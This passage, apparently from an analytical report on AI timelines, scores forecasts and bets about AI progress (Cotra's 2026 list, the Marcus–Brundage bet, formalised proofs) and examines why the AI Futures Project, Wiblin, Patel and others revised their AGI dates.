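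The steady growth of METR's horizon favours the scaling-suffices view over the missing-ingredient view as a whole by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.4. This is a judgement, made without counting again the success of coding agents and the fall in error rates. Proponents of scaling correctly predicted that models would finish longer jobs without a new kind of memory. The factor is small because LeCun, Sutton and Patel can all accept rapid progress on self-contained software tasks. It would have been larger if METR's testers had known the code as well as an employee does.

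For the gap in messy work, a reasonable range for the likelihood ratio is 0.7 to 1.1 for scaling-suffices against the missing-ingredient view as a whole, and 0.6 to 1 against the version in which continual learning is missing. The gap slightly favours the critics, because they were more confident that there would be one, but the sixteenfold rise in the freelance score within 13 months favours scaling-suffices. The range is lower against the continual-learning version because the gap looks largest where insiders have knowledge that a newcomer lacks, as Patel and Byrnes predicted.

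## Predictions made in advance and how they turned out

Both sides can usually explain a result once it is known, so being able to explain it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A forecast with fixed wording, a deadline and a probability is stronger evidence, because it records how likely the outcome seemed to the forecaster beforehand.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five of them by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the other five. In August she scored the list early, with a lot of help from two AI models, and published the results in the same newsletter.

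| Task | Chance she gave | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | 80% | Probably done |
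| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Win at the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats admired examples | 20% | Not yet |
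| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous |

AI progressed much faster in mathematics than Cotra expected. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and she thought AI had beaten the harder forecast "in spirit" because it had settled more than a dozen open questions. She was unsure whether an agent could explain its work well enough to write the paper. Claude's 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP, which appeared in November, removes most of that doubt, although Anthropic's staff helped with the presentation.

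Cotra was sure she would have heard if an AI had planned a wedding by itself, because plenty of people would pay for such a service. She expected poor reliability and judgement to cause serious problems in a project of that size. It was unclear whether an agent had organised even a birthday party. One of her AI assistants rated it likely that this had happened without anyone documenting it, the other rated it unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards the second view.

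Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the list may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

### Scoring the list

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts like these in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference:

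Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

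Each of Cotra's forecasts adds 0.04 to her total if the likelier outcome happens and 0.64 if it does not. Her deadline is 31 December 2026, so the score is still provisional. If the visual novel counts as done and AI manages none of the four other unlikely tasks, three items decide the result:

| Birthday party and short video | Mathematics paper | Forecasts that went the unlikely way | Brier score |
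|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | Counts | 3 | 0.22 |
| Both succeed | Counts | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both succeed | Does not count | 0 | 0.04 |

Even a score of 0.22 would not show that her probabilities were poor. If they were all right and the ten outcomes were independent, she would still score 0.22 or worse about a third of the time. The Brier rule also penalises too much optimism and too much pessimism in the same way, so the score does not show that, in the first row, she was too optimistic about parties and videos and too pessimistic about mathematics.

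### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Cotra had also forecast METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, with ten months of the year left. She did not rely on the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

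Her second guess may turn out to be a slight overcorrection. METR's November update suggested that GPT-6 Astra could do some tasks that take a person a working week. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and horizons double every 3.6 months, the trend reaches roughly 85 hours at the end of December, well above her first guess and a little below her second.

A year earlier, she had overestimated 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark in a forecasting survey but underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that the survey's starting figure for revenue was too low, which would explain part of that error.

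### The Marcus and Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

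The terms divide the tasks by the level of human ability they require:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
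| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage therefore needs at least two of the four hardest tasks to win. A panel of judges will decide, and the terms allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

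Marcus did well on a shorter-term forecast. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten.

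### Has AI already done the proof task?

Converting proofs is the most likely exception to Marcus's claim. When he made the bet, converting one serious theorem took people several years, as Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just received a five-year grant to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

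Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents converted the whole proof into 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days in August 2026. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of which statements depended on which. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents built on existing libraries and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he compiled the code himself, ran a program that compares the theorem with its official statement, and found that it checks out.

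In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by company staff, did the work in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Both projects were far larger than anything the bet requires. A footnote to the terms limits the test to proofs that use only results already in formal libraries, or results the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. Staff direction should not disqualify Axiom Math's work either, because the terms require "little or no human involvement" in the books, screenplays and discoveries, but not in the proofs. Cost might be a problem for projects of this size. Anthropic's agents produced about six billion tokens,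 so the total would stay within $1 million only if the average cost was less than about $167 per million tokens.

However, the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, and the footnote requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Anthropic and Axiom Math chose their own theorems. A system that could convert 90% of papers would pass a 20-paper test only 12% of the time, and it would need to convert nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing. Two successes cannot establish that level of reliability. The judges would also have to decide what to do if one of the 20 papers contained a mistake, since nobody can faithfully convert a flawed proof into a valid one.

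Evidence from ordinary papers is therefore more relevant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his own research and explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can do the same. This suggests that AI can now verify more than showcase results, although people who follow the instructions choose which papers to try and can help when the model gets stuck.

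Marcus's statement is defensible only in that nobody has run the 20-paper test. A current system would more likely than not pass it. That would not have greatly surprised forecasters on Metaculus, who in early 2025 gave AI a 90% chance of doing the task before 2030. AI may also be close to doing the video game task, given Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, but the games in that benchmark are much simpler than most commercial ones.

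The bet is also useful because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because most people could not write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system could have the full range of ordinary human abilities and Brundage could still lose the bet.

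### More forecasts that were too slow

François Chollet wrote in February 2026 that he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about one year" before models mastered it. He also warned that scores would rise fast if the big developers targeted the test directly. After Astra's result in September, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated, according to commenters who quoted him in replies to intenex.

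That error may be smaller than it sounds. If his forecast meant an even chance of mastery within a year, with the same chance each month until the test was mastered, then the chance of mastery within seven months was 1 − 0.5^(7/12), or 33%, so his own forecast made the outcome moderately likely. Mastery still counts against his theory, because the test penalises extra moves and so requires roughly human efficiency, which the theory says language models lack. But it counts less heavily if he already thought that developers might get there within a year, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of the range of 1.5 to 4 given earlier for the ARC-AGI-3 result against his version of the missing-ingredient view.

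In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged people who thought dangerous AI might be only a few years away. They offered even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
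- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Matthew Barnett conceded their bet on longer AI timelines in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu did so that December, both well before the deadline. Barnett gave two reasons on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*: he had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and he had not noticed that existing trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

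The terms were also harsher on Barnett and Besiroglu than they look. If the seven events were independent and each had a 23% probability, they would have had only an even chance of winning. They could also lose without any progress on robots or cars, because any two of the other five events were enough. Barnett had pointed out at the time that AI could do well on a handful of benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy, and losing the bet did not refute that.

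### Forecasts that were too fast

Many people have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marks as mostly false. In 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false in the relevant sense, because counting lines of code does not measure how much of the work AI does.

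Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, so his Brier score for that forecast was 0.36. Less than 11 months after his deadline, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. McLau had the wrong year and the wrong company, and Alpöge directed the work closely. Still, it would have been a bigger mistake to conclude from the failure at the end of 2025 that language models could not contribute to such proofs.

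We can't use these cases to estimate how often enthusiasts are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger (2026) counts four misses among the five forecasts it has settled, but the site deliberately collects the loudest forecasts. Taylor also warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect rapid progress. Sceptics who expect little to happen next year often don't say so.

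### Why an error about speed can mean so little

A surprising outcome can add a lot to a forecaster's Brier total and still be weak evidence for one hypothesis over another, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how probable the outcome was under each hypothesis. Take Cotra's forecast about the mathematics paper, and suppose, with invented numbers, that such a paper had a 22% chance of appearing in 2026 if scaling suffices and a 19% chance if an ingredient is missing. Someone who gives the scaling-suffices view a 40% chance would then forecast about 20%, as Cotra did. If the paper appears, that person adds 0.64 to their Brier total, the largest penalty on Cotra's list. But the likelihood ratio is only 0.22/0.19, or about 1.16, so their belief in the scaling-suffices view rises from 40% to just under 44%.

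The two probabilities are close because neither view implies much about dates. Someone can believe that current methods will reach general intelligence in 2045, and LeCun and Sutton can accept fast progress in mathematics while expecting no household robots. Failures can be weak evidence for the same reason. If AI had a 25% chance of planning a wedding in 2026 under one view and a 12% chance under the other, its failure would be about 0.85 times as likely under the first view as under the second (0.75/0.88). The failure would be stronger evidence if it continued for several years while agents became reliable at other long tasks.

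Most of the results behind these forecasts were already counted in earlier sections, so only the forecasters' errors are new evidence, and those errors went in both directions. A reasonable range for their likelihood ratio, set by judgement, is 0.95 to 1.1 for the scaling-suffices view against the missing-ingredient view as a whole. The range could be narrower if more people from each side had given probabilities for the same tasks, because that would show directly where the two views disagree.

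## How forecasters have revised their dates

Forecasters use different milestones for AGI, and they sometimes change their dates for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. A run of earlier dates is therefore an uncertain sign that current methods are working. People often rely on it because nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

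The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes regular revisions with reasons. It uses three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
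- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, although it demands more than the ordinary range of human abilities.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a world in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. That timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

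| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Somewhat after 2027 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The later dates of December 2025 came largely from a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, in significant part because it assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research. Lifland's median for AGI had already moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model.

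The April revision had more to do with AI itself. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new measurements of METR's time horizon, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also mentioned Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and gave a little weight to company researchers who still expected automated research soon.

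A simple calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes might matter. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles steadily. Reaching three years of work, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. About three-quarters of the saving comes from the measured trend and a quarter from a judgement about how long the horizon needs to be. The group's full model is more complicated, and his median moved by only about a year and a half.

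In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had added two forecasting methods, one based on revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the second method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding, gave an earlier date.

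The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody knows well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, which some of them had not assumed before.

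Press reports have confused these milestones and dates. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. But 2027 was the group's most likely year when it published its forecast, and its medians were already later. The 2034 date also cannot be his January median for an Automated Coder, which was late 2029. By October he had moved his dates earlier twice, so the headline was wrong about the direction of his latest revisions.

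### A report from inside Anthropic

The group made its biggest recent change on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every author now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

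The main cause of the revision was a METR report. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4%.

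In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%. AI's contribution to research speed was one of the measures that lagged in August, but three months later they judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved a great deal in those months, but some of the change probably came from METR's access to Anthropic, which let outsiders see more.

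Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, according to one model. Tadepalli also distrusts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. From this, he calculates that AI makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If the effects of computing power and AI multiply, progress would be nearly 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the bottom of METR's range.

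His other objection matters more here. The METR report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that an automated researcher could then master every other field, where data may be scarce and results slow to arrive. People who expect general intelligence to arrive late often dispute that step.

### Karpathy, Wiblin, Chollet and Patel

Andrej Karpathy reversed his view of coding agents in about two months. In a sceptical interview on 17 October 2025, he said the bottleneck was "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (recounted by Wiblin). Because he used these tools himself, his change of mind is good evidence that they had improved. But the December passage is about programming and gives no new date for AGI.

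Wiblin's own revision, recorded on 3 July 2026, was more systematic. He reviewed seven pieces of evidence from the year and moved his date for AGI about one year earlier:

| Evidence | Effect on his date |
|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue grew far faster than he had expected, with Anthropic's reaching an annual rate of $47 billion in May | Earlier |
| METR's time horizon kept doubling about every four months | None, since he had expected it |
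| Claude Mythos brought about six months of progress in three, after which the old rate seemed to return | Earlier, by a little |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Earlier |
| Agents still struggled to run businesses | Later |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| AI's costs on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of a person's | Earlier |

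He also counted the arrival of useful agents, which came about a year earlier than he would have guessed. In January he had worried that models were improving mainly by thinking for longer and would soon cost more than people, but the evidence in the last row changed his mind. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He was a little surprised in July that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, and METR's November report casts doubt on his view that the old rate of progress had returned.

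Wiblin moved his date earlier but still sees a real chance that AGI will take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows how many skills an AI needs to do AI research unaided. Crucial abilities, such as learning from little data or having original insights, may be mostly missing from current models and hard to train with current methods. It is also unclear how much training on automatically checkable tasks helps with other work. Automated researchers might still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. He adds that by 2030 AI companies will be using so many of the world's chips that they can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries.

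In a passage that a commenter quoted in a discussion of OpenAI's model, François Chollet wrote that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and that the speed of progress would surprise many people. He gave no date for AGI in that passage, old or new, so it would be a mistake to report that he had halved his estimate of the time until AGI.

Dwarkesh Patel has brought his forecast for superintelligence forward by several years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027, because he thinks AI will soon match the best human AI researchers and then make years of progress in a single year. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated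 his view that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. He changed his date because he thinks flawed models may be good enough at research to invent better ones.

### Surveys and panels

Forecasts in the best-known surveys of AI researchers have also moved earlier. AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, found that between 2022 and 2023 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The 2023 survey also came before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe now.

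Forecasts on the public website Metaculus moved further. According to Sarma and colleagues, its users once thought AGI was about 50 years away, but by 2025 they expected it in about five, even under a definition that includes robotics.

The AI Impacts surveys were about dates, so their results can't contradict the survey about methods in which 76% of 475 researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI. A researcher who expects someone to find a missing ingredient by 2040 could consistently give a date of 2047 and call scaling alone "very unlikely" to succeed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the methods survey in March 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3 but before the coding agents and mathematical results of the following year.

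Few group forecasts have resolved so far, but those that have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and AI specialists how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

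Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same order over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found his own forecasts too slow as well. This record is a good reason to take specialists' near-term dates more seriously, but it covers one period of fast progress, which favours whoever was most optimistic.

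### How much should a forecaster move?

If forecasters keep changing their minds, are they learning or overreacting? Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test in 2021, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It applies to a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, … p_T for one yes-or-no event:

movement = the sum of the squared changes, (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

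A forecaster's uncertainty about an event can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability they give it. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a forecaster's average future belief must equal their present one.

The invented release from the start of the report illustrates the rule. A belief of 40% had a 0.36 chance of rising to 66.7% and a 0.64 chance of falling to 25%. Expected movement is 0.36 × 0.267² + 0.64 × 0.15² = 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and averages 0.36 × 0.222 + 0.64 × 0.1875 = 0.20 afterwards, so its expected reduction is also 0.04. If the success happens, however, movement is 0.071 and uncertainty falls by only 0.018. Because one forecaster can move four times as much as uncertainty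 falls without making a mistake, the test needs many series of forecasts.

Here are three invented forecasters who estimate the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028:

| Series | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 45%, 60%, 80% | 0.165 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 57.5%, 65%, 72.5%, 80% | 0.0225 | 0.09 |

If many forecasts reversed direction, as in the first pattern, it would suggest that people react too strongly to each piece of news. Repeated small steps in the same direction, as in the third, would suggest that they react too weakly, since each step makes the next easier to predict. The AI Futures Project's dates look more like the first pattern, because they moved later and then earlier, while Metaculus's look more like the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly complains that many of November's revisions made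 up for earlier failures to update. People who already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their internal progress had less reason to be surprised by METR.

The test applies only loosely to median dates, because the rule about average future beliefs holds for probabilities but not for medians. Suppose someone thinks an Automated Coder has a 55% chance of arriving in 2028 and will otherwise arrive in 2040. The median is 2028. Evidence that favours the later date by 1.5 to 1 lowers the 55% to 45%, which moves the median to 2040. Medians can also change when nothing surprising happens. If an event has the same chance of happening each year and the median is five years away, then after a year without it the median is still five years away, so the calendar date is a year later.

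New evidence can also justify more uncertainty about dates. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project wrote in reply to a reader that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise, because evidence for later dates spreads the probability over more years.

Forecasters could avoid most of these problems by publishing the chance of one fixed milestone by one fixed date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so they seem much further apart by date than by probability.

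### Why a new date need not mean a new view

The causes of these revisions vary a great deal, and several have no bearing on whether scaling suffices:

| Revision | Main causes |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (later) | A new model with different assumptions |
| Karpathy, December 2025 (no date) | Using better coding agents |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (earlier) | Longer time horizons, a lower requirement for an Automated Coder, and revenue |
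| Wiblin, July 2026 (earlier) | Better agents, revenue, lower costs and faster research |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (slightly earlier) | New methods and revised inputs |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (earlier) | METR's report on Anthropic |
| Patel, November 2026 (earlier) | Progress on checkable tasks, and the argument that AI will automate AI research |

People on both sides can accept that revenue shows customers find current systems useful. The effect of mood on forecasts is harder to isolate, since few people cite it as a reason. Wiblin says that feelings about AI have swung widely since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. GPT-5 was on trend in August 2025, but the public saw it as a flop. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), from the same month, gives a more careful reason for adjusting a forecast. Progress that year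 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but the very large jump he had thought possible had not come. Forecasters also revise their dates without any news. In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster moved to slightly later dates mostly by thinking more carefully.

Even strong new evidence about when AGI will arrive can leave the probability of the scaling-suffices view unchanged. For example, someone might give that view a 40% chance, and think AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if the view is right and a 20% chance if an ingredient is missing. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. If they then become convinced that AI will speed up the search for new methods, they might raise the 70% to 85% and the 20% to 50%. The chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 64%, but their belief in the scaling-suffices view is still 40%. These numbers are invented,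 but Patel reasoned in much the same way in November.

The same observation can bring a forecast date forward and give the critics some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models' time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four, and now expects faster progress. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The horizon on easily checked tasks is therefore about 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work, which is what we would expect if skills trained on checkable tasks carry over poorly.

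The acceleration at Anthropic is the main new observation behind these revisions. It slightly favours the scaling-suffices view, because models without a new learning mechanism appear to be helping with a wide range of research work. But it is also consistent with the view that developers will add a missing ingredient, and people who hold that view may now expect the ingredient sooner. A reasonable likelihood ratio for scaling-suffices against the missing-ingredient view as a whole is between 1 and 1.15, a range set by judgement. The revisions themselves add almost no further evidence, because the forecasters were responding to evidence already counted.
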